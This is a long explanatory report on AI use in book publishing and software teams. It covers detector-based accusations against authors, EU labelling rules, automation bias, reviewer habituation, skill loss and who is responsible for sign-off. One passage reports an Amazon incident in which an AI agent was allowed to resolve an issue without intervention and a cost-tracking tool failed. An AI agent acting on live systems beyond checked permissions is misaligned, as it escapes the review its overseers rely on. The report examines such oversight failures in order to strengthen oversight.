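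In March 2026 a New York Times reporter approached Hachette with evidence that the book appeared to be machine-written. Hachette announced its decision later that day, citing "a thorough and lengthy review of the text". The Authors Guild asks what that review consisted of and whether Ballard had a chance to respond. If her account is right, a high detector score could accurately reflect the text but mislead a publisher about what she did. To check her account, a publisher would need both the version she gave her editor and the version she got back.

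Schmidt, in *What Publishers Must Ask Themselves Now*, objects to how the evidence emerged. She cites a report that a publishing consultant first heard about the book from a Pangram employee who sold the detector. If the report is right, a publisher has reason to commission its own examination, though the score could still be correct.

Fourteen publishers bid for Falade's crime novel, and a Macmillan imprint offered over $2 million, but the book was never published. After an editor raised doubts, Falade's agents told publishers that "we are no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", according to The Substack Post's *An author’s $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*. The agents said he had earlier assured them that he hadn't used AI as a resource in the writing or editing. Falade has called the accusations racially motivated and hired a lawyer.

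He also posted messages and emails about the book that date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They are good evidence that the project was his and that he began it without a chatbot. They can't show who wrote the sentences in the 2026 manuscript. Establishing that would require drafts from the years in between. His agents said only that they could no longer vouch for the book's history, which is a narrower claim than an accusation.

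Simon & Schuster, by contrast, published *Daggermouth*, a self-published romance it had acquired, on 28 July, the day after The Atlantic reported the 60% score. According to Hindustan Times, a spokesperson said the company stood behind Wolfe and objected to drawing conclusions from detectors that produce false positives. Schmidt reports that the novel sold over 31,000 copies in its first week and reached the top of the New York Times hardcover fiction list.

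Hachette and Simon & Schuster reached opposite decisions about books that the same detector scored at 78% and 60%, a gap too small to explain the difference. Hachette may have found more in its own review, and *Daggermouth* was already a bestseller that would have been expensive to drop. Neither publisher has released enough evidence for an outsider to judge who is right, and the sales figures show only that readers liked the book.

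### What publishers should do about a flag

The Authors Guild advises publishers never to cancel a contract or pull a book because of accusations or a detector score alone, which it considers a material breach of contract. It asks publishers that use detectors to disclose their methods, keep up with the tools' accuracy and give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves. In October 2026 it followed this with *AI Best Practices for Publishers*, which covers detectors and undisclosed AI use. The Guild issued the guidance in response to authors' fear of false accusations, and also asks authors to be transparent about using AI.

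Publishers are choosing different policies. Gary reports that Haymon, an Austrian publisher, will require authors to declare any AI use in their contracts but has no plans to scan manuscripts routinely. The French group Madrigall, which owns Gallimard and Flammarion, intends to run a detector on submissions from January 2027. When it announced the plan, it didn't say which detector it would use or what would happen to a flagged manuscript.

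A publisher can reasonably talk to an author when a detector flags their work, because a wrong flag then wastes only an hour or two of their time. If a flag leads straight to rejection, the publisher will never discover which flags were wrong. A publisher that scans should therefore tell the author which passages caused concern, ask about specific uses of AI, look at the drafts, and then judge what it finds against the contract. An author who used a model for research may not have broken the contract, even if the editor dislikes that use.

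### The European disclosure rule

European Union law also requires some publishers to label machine-written text. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that supply AI systems (providers) must mark the systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Organisations that use the systems (deployers) must disclose that deepfakes and certain published texts were made with AI.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted this year gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. The extension covers only marking, so publishers can't use it to postpone labelling. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

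The EU AI Act's labelling rule for text covers only AI-generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. In guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission interprets "matters of public interest" broadly. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists politics, justice, public health, consumer safety, and cultural, financial or scientific developments open to public debate. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a novel needs no label even if a model wrote all of it.

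An exception also covers text that has had human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, review under the guidelines means examining the substance of the text, including fact-checking. Superficial or automated checks don't qualify, and whoever holds editorial responsibility must be publicly identifiable. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

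The examples below show how the rule would probably work in practice.

| Text | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| AI-written article on hospital waiting times, which an editor has fact-checked and a named publisher answers for | No |
| The same article after a silent approval by someone who only skimmed it | Yes |
| The same article, if a model rewrites its conclusion after the editor signs off | Yes, unless an editor reviews it again |
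| AI-written romance novel | No |
| AI-written advertisement for a phone case | Usually no |

The exception therefore depends mostly on whether someone checked the text, and hardly at all on how much of it a machine wrote. Publishers have an incentive to check, because a proper review exempts them from labelling the text. An unlabelled article may also be entirely machine-written. A fact-checker's record of claims, checks and text versions would be useful evidence that the exception applies.

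A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a standard way to comply and offers an optional EU icon for labels. In July the Commission found the code adequate but said that signing it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that media companies that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures. But the code doesn't replace the guidelines, so a newsroom whose editors approve content with little review would be taking a risk.

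### How readers respond, and why authors keep quiet

Readers judge a work more harshly when they think a machine wrote it. Dibia summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, whether or not people already suspected it. In an older study, people preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as computer-written. Research at Villanova University found that readers couldn't tell AI short stories from human ones and often rated the AI stories higher, but liked them best when they believed a person had written them, according to E15's *Zákazníci chtějí jistotu. Na knihy míří nálepky „napsáno člověkem“*.

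Suspicion that a work is machine-written can harm it even when it carries no AI label. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being machine-written. The share was 5.7% for gardening books and 35.1% for books about generative AI, though the latter is only 13 of 37 reviews. The sample consisted of reviews that gave low ratings and that other customers had found helpful, so it shows what a shopper is likely to see, not how common the suspicion is among all readers.

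Some of these reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Others cited evidence, such as an author who didn't appear to exist or chatbot replies left in the text. A publisher should take complaints with such evidence seriously, especially if several reviewers independently report the same thing. A bookshop can't rely on star ratings to reveal the problem. The book that drew the most suspicion had an average of 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

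Authors have good reason to expect a penalty for disclosing that they used AI. Hindustan Times reports that Emma Dries, a literary agent, was excited by a non-fiction writer's work but turned the writer down after they admitted to frequently using AI for inspiration. The writer already had several other offers. Dries would presumably not have turned down a writer who had said nothing.

It isn't surprising, then, that few people disclose AI use. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) cites a check of 200 random research articles that found only two declarations. Nobody knows how many of the articles had AI use to declare, so the compliance rate could be 2% if 100 did, or 20% if only ten did. None of the Amazon books in which Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text disclosed it to readers.

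The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) proposes that journals replace detailed reports of AI use with a signed statement in which authors take responsibility for the work and confirm that it meets the journal's standards. Journals would also say clearly that using AI isn't grounds for rejection. This would suit research articles, where soundness matters most, but it wouldn't be enough for a novel, because the publisher still needs to know whether it can claim copyright in the text.

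A more specific disclosure may also be fairer to authors. In a French survey that Gary cites, 66% of respondents wanted a compulsory "written with AI" notice, but such a notice could cover anything from a corrected typo to several hundred generated pages. Robert Laffont, a French publisher, plans to release a novel by Sébastien Bailly in February 2027 that began as a draft generated mainly with Claude, which Bailly says he spent a year reworking. Readers would learn far more from a sentence on the copyright page explaining this process than from the standard notice.

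## Keeping human reviewers competent and someone responsible

Many safeguards end with approval by a named person, such as an editor or engineer. That approval is only useful if the person could have found the errors and was free to reject the work.

### Why capable people accept wrong output

Automation bias can make people follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. An editor who accepts a model's false correction to a date makes an error of commission. An editor who reads only the sentences an AI reviewer flagged is likely to make errors of omission.

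The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took more work, or when they thought well of AI. An approval system that needs one click to accept a change but a written explanation to reject it discourages reviewers from rejecting bad changes in the same way.

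Professionals may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. However, an expert in an experiment knows their decisions are being studied, and usually doesn't have a backlog of work.

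The effect of time pressure on automation bias is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes earlier findings as ambiguous. But too little time limits what even a sceptical reviewer can check.

Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, reports that engineers at his company, Mergify, each produced 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 and 2.7 in 2026. If every pull request takes a colleague 30 minutes to review, the average engineer's reviewing time has risen from 39 to 81 minutes a day. Danjou runs up to seven AI sessions in parallel and says this makes his judgement shallower. His company sells tools for managing merges, so it benefits if readers see review as a bottleneck.

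### Approving more and commenting less

Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to a system. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

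The change is larger between the first and last tenths of people's reviews:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same results for experience and date, but it uses the same collection of pull requests, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

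The main alternative explanation is that the agents got better. All of them received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that the drop in comments points to habituation, because reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But people comment less on changes they approve. If approvals averaged 0.3 comments and other reviews 1.3, a rise in the approval rate from 27.9% to 42.4% would lower the overall average from 1.02 to 0.88, about two-thirds of the drop in the table, even if everyone read as carefully as before.

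Reviews also came later, at a median of 13.5 hours after submission instead of 3.9, probably because the queue was longer. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed, but weaker evidence that they became careless. Planting the same kinds of error early and late in people's reviewing careers would test habituation better.

### What people understand of code they did not write

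A careful reviewer also needs to understand the work. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers solve one small programming task alone and another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third. They then planted errors in both solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find the errors.

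| | Code they wrote alone | Code they wrote with a chatbot | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Flags that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute to the search for errors, which is worthwhile for a task this small. The difference in search time might grow in a larger program. Participants said they had found many of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, so the difference might shrink after a month, when they have forgotten it.

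The last column is closest to a reviewer's position. Participants missed a third of the errors in the unseen code, even though it was a single short method. They also spent twice as long on it as on their own code, although it had five planted errors and the other code had four.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied a larger task in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Everyone built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but scored substantially lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on questions about their own code. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot's users, despite starting with more complete code.

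Agent users' prior knowledge of web development had little to do with the quality of their first programs, but their understanding depended strongly on it. A manager therefore can't tell from finished work who is competent to review it.

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of the field, discusses *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), a study of 621 diaries by 207 students. Some students accepted working code without knowing why it worked, then had trouble when they needed to change it. The review points out that heavy AI use can create little comprehension debt if people test and explain what they accept, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot. It makes more sense to ask who can explain each critical component than to count how much code AI wrote.

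Some teams respond to the debt by handing maintenance back to AI. A practitioner quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) gives the bug to the model, asks for a fix and reruns the tests. This keeps the software running, but it makes the team even more dependent on the model and leaves them with no one to turn to when the model's fix is wrong.

### Evidence that the code itself is no harder to maintain

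Not every study finds harm from AI assistance. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistance and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned the results to other developers, who didn't know the code and extended it without AI. Whether the first developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long the second task took or to the quality of the code.

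This result is compatible with comprehension debt, because a stranger has to learn the code from scratch no matter who wrote it. Normally the original developer can help or take over, but the other experiments suggest that developers who relied heavily on AI are less able to. There could also be a small difference that the experiment didn't detect. Borg and colleagues ran it in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so it can't settle whether large changes by agents are easy to maintain.

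In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu and Poonacha K. (2025) found that code needed more rework to meet projects' standards after GitHub Copilot arrived. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own. If that pattern continues, the people best able to judge code will get less practice writing it.

### Which uses of AI preserve skill

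*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 developers, most with at least seven years' experience, did two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without one. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the figure as 17%. The biggest gap was in debugging, a skill that reviewers need. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to it.

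How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
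| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. But these groups are small, and people chose their own approach. Someone who already understood the library poorly might have needed more help with debugging, so the behaviour in the last row may partly be a result of poor understanding rather than its cause.

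Other studies have the same weakness but reach similar conclusions. Balepur and colleagues found lower comprehension among students who pasted in the task as their prompt or accepted the agent's edits automatically. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found that skills grew more slowly where AI appeared to have replaced practice, except among users who had been on the rosters of elite contests.

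A sensible working rule is to ask for code in small pieces and to explain each piece in one's own words before accepting it. Seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed already ask for smaller pieces, and ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially.

### Practices that may keep reviewers alert

Reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, so it has better evidence than the other practices in this section. Showing reviewers the AI's explanations is less dependable, because explanations sometimes increase over-reliance and help mainly when they make the output easy to verify.

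Recording both verdicts also lets a team measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure that counts how often people abandon a correct first judgement because of wrong output. Suppose a reviewer at first judges 160 of 200 items correctly. After seeing the AI's output, they correct 20 of their mistakes, but the output is wrong on 16 of the items they had right, and they switch to the wrong answer on eight of those. Their final score rises to 172, so the AI helps overall. But a team that tracked only the final score wouldn't notice that the reviewer switched half the time when the AI was wrong about something they had right.

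**Unaided work.** Reviewers could take turns doing some tasks without AI, perhaps one in ten. The experiments on skill make it plausible that this would help them stay competent, though none tested such an arrangement. Telling reviewers not to use AI may not be enough. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of people told to work without AI used it anyway, and around 25% still did after stricter warnings. A short conversation about how the reviewer solved the task would make cheating harder and show what they understand.

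Yu and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers, so that nobody reviews too large a share of the agents' work. They haven't tested this either, and a newcomer to the code is likely to miss more. Rotating among two or three people who know the component is a reasonable compromise.

Managers can plant errors in the work to give reviewers something to find and to measure how many they catch. Without planted errors, a reviewer who checks ten items a day may go a week without seeing an error if one item in 50 has one. Oertel and colleagues used planted errors only to measure understanding, so their study doesn't show that planting keeps reviewers alert. The measurements are also rough. Someone who finds 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%, so managers should pool results across a team and not use them to rank individuals. Software must also block all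 planted errors from release in case reviewers miss them.

**Workload caps.** A cap should be set in minutes, because ten small changes may take less time to review than one large one. If a reviewer has two hours a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the limit is six reviews. When 15 items arrive, someone has to decide which nine can wait or go through a quicker check. Without a cap, the reviewer makes that decision by skimming, without telling anyone. The case for caps rests mostly on this arithmetic, since the research on time pressure is mixed.

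Reviewers need the authority to stop a release without a manager's permission, and rejecting should take no more effort than approving. A reviewer who knows that the launch date is fixed has little reason to look for serious problems. Yu and colleagues suggest auditing anyone who approves many changes in a row, but the number that triggers an audit has to suit the work. If 90% of changes deserve approval, a careful reviewer has a 12% chance of approving all of any given 20 consecutive changes.

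### What signing off should mean

People may feel less responsible for work that they did with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% for those without it. A signature can restore responsibility only if the signer knows what it covers. It should commit them to having examined specific parts of the work, to being able to explain those parts, and to helping with any correction. For the invoice download described earlier, a sign-off might be:

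> I read the permission check and tested it as two different customers. I did not read the code for the PDF layout. I had 40 minutes, which was enough, and I could have rejected the change. I am the contact for any problems with access until 1 March.

Publishers in 2026 mostly hold the writer responsible. Book contracts require authors to promise original work, and Ars Technica fired the reporter whose article contained invented quotations. By contrast, the European labelling rules require a publisher that wants the exemption to identify who holds editorial responsibility. Software companies tend to hold the engineer who approves a change responsible for it. When nobody approves a change, as with some at Meta, responsibility should fall on whoever vetted the instructions and decided that such changes could skip review.

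In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which blocked checkout for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The reported rule would have put more of the responsibility on senior staff.

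Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false, and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers don't need senior sign-off. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents complicate this account. Roytburg cites a CNBC report in which a senior vice president announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Financial Times reported that a meeting document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents until someone deleted the phrase. Amazon could have added checks to all critical changes without making a rule about AI, so both sides may be partly right. The public evidence doesn't establish that Amazon adopted the sign-off rule.

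Such a rule would also take a lot of senior engineers' time. At 20 minutes per change, a senior engineer who signed off for eight colleagues, each producing 2.7 changes a day as at Mergify, would spend more than seven hours a day on sign-offs. Many of them would probably become silent approvals.

### When the reviewer could not have caught the error

A serious objection to sign-off rules is that they blame people for errors they had no real chance of catching. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues supports this objection. If careful people miss a third of the errors in a short piece of unfamiliar code, a single miss is not evidence of negligence.

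An earlier failure at Amazon's cloud business shows how a company's description of the cause can affect who seems responsible. In December 2025, a tool for tracking cloud costs failed in one region. Amazon attributes this to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Both accounts could be true if the agent had too much access and nobody checked what it was about to do. Those responsible for the "user error" would then include whoever set the permissions and whoever let the agent run alone. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which allows changes to live systems, so a reviewer has a chance to prevent such damage.

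Ronacher compares the situation to the textile industry, where the factory took over responsibility for bad cloth from the weaver. He doesn't know how software companies might do the same. A company can't take back a customer's leaked invoice the way a factory can replace bad cloth, so someone still has to be able to prevent the leak.

Removing names altogether would leave no one with a reason to demand enough time for a review. A better answer is to make each person responsible only for what they control:

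| Who | What they should answer for |
|---|---|
| Author or submitter | The sources and tests, and any gaps they know about |
| Reviewer | The parts they say they checked |
| Manager or commissioning editor | Whether the reviewer had the time, knowledge and authority to do it |
| Organisation | Telling the people affected, correcting the error and paying for the harm |

After a failure, the first question is whether a competent person with the same time and information as the reviewer would probably have found the error. If not, the manager or the organisation should be held responsible.

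### Correcting an error after release

Some errors will get through, so every organisation that delegates work needs an error log. Each entry should record what was wrong, how someone found it, which checks it passed, what caused it and what changed afterwards. The log should also include near misses. Amazon says it reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers, which lets engineers fix a cause before it does serious harm.

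Suppose a customer tells the shop with 10,000 machine-written product descriptions that a cereal bar described as "nut-free" has almonds in its ingredient list. The shop handles the report in this order:

1. **Stop the harm.** An employee takes the bar off sale within 15 minutes, before anyone knows the cause. Restoring the previous description wouldn't be safe, because it might make the same claim.

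2. **Tell the people affected.** The shop emails the 340 customers who bought the bar and publishes a correction. Fixing the web page alone wouldn't help someone who has the bar in a cupboard.

3. **Find the cause.** The supplier changed the recipe in March, but the model worked from last year's product sheet. The reviewer compared the description with the same sheet and found that they matched.

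4. **Search for the same error.** A script compares all 1,200 food descriptions with the suppliers' current ingredient lists and finds six more errors. Two also say "nut-free", while the other four concern milk or sesame, so a text search for the original phrase would have missed them.

5. **Change the procedure.** The system now refuses any product sheet that is older than the supplier's latest recipe. The script runs on every food description before release and whenever a supplier updates a list. An employee tests the new rule by submitting the old cereal-bar sheet and confirming that the system rejects it.

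More sampling would not have solved this. A random sample of 100 food descriptions had about a 46% chance of including one of the seven errors, and a reviewer with the old sheet would have approved the error anyway. The reviewer isn't to blame, so the person who manages supplier data takes charge of the fix. A reminder to check the date would have been weaker than a rule the software enforces, because people forget reminders.

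Code and books need different versions of the first two steps. Engineers can often roll back a faulty change, but they also have to repair any data it altered, and later changes may depend on it. A publisher can update an ebook quickly but can't edit printed copies already sold, so it has to issue a public correction or, if the main claims no longer hold, a retraction.

The organisation should also decide in advance which events will reduce delegation. After a failure, people who benefit from the faster output have an incentive to call it a one-off. The shop might set these conditions:

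- After any error that could seriously hurt someone, a person reviews every item in that category before release.
- After four or more errors in a monthly sample of 100, the shop doubles the share of items that people check. If the true error rate is 1%, this will happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate is 5%, it will happen in about 74%.
- If reviewers as a group find fewer than half of the planted errors, the shop releases less until they improve.
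- If nobody can explain a critical part of the shop's software, agents stop adding features to it until someone can.

The cereal bar meets the first condition, so a person now reviews all new food descriptions against current ingredient lists. The shop will go back to sampling once the script has caught all of 300 planted allergen errors and three months have passed without a reviewer finding an allergen error that the script missed. Catching all 300 would put the script's miss rate at no more than about 1% for errors of that kind.
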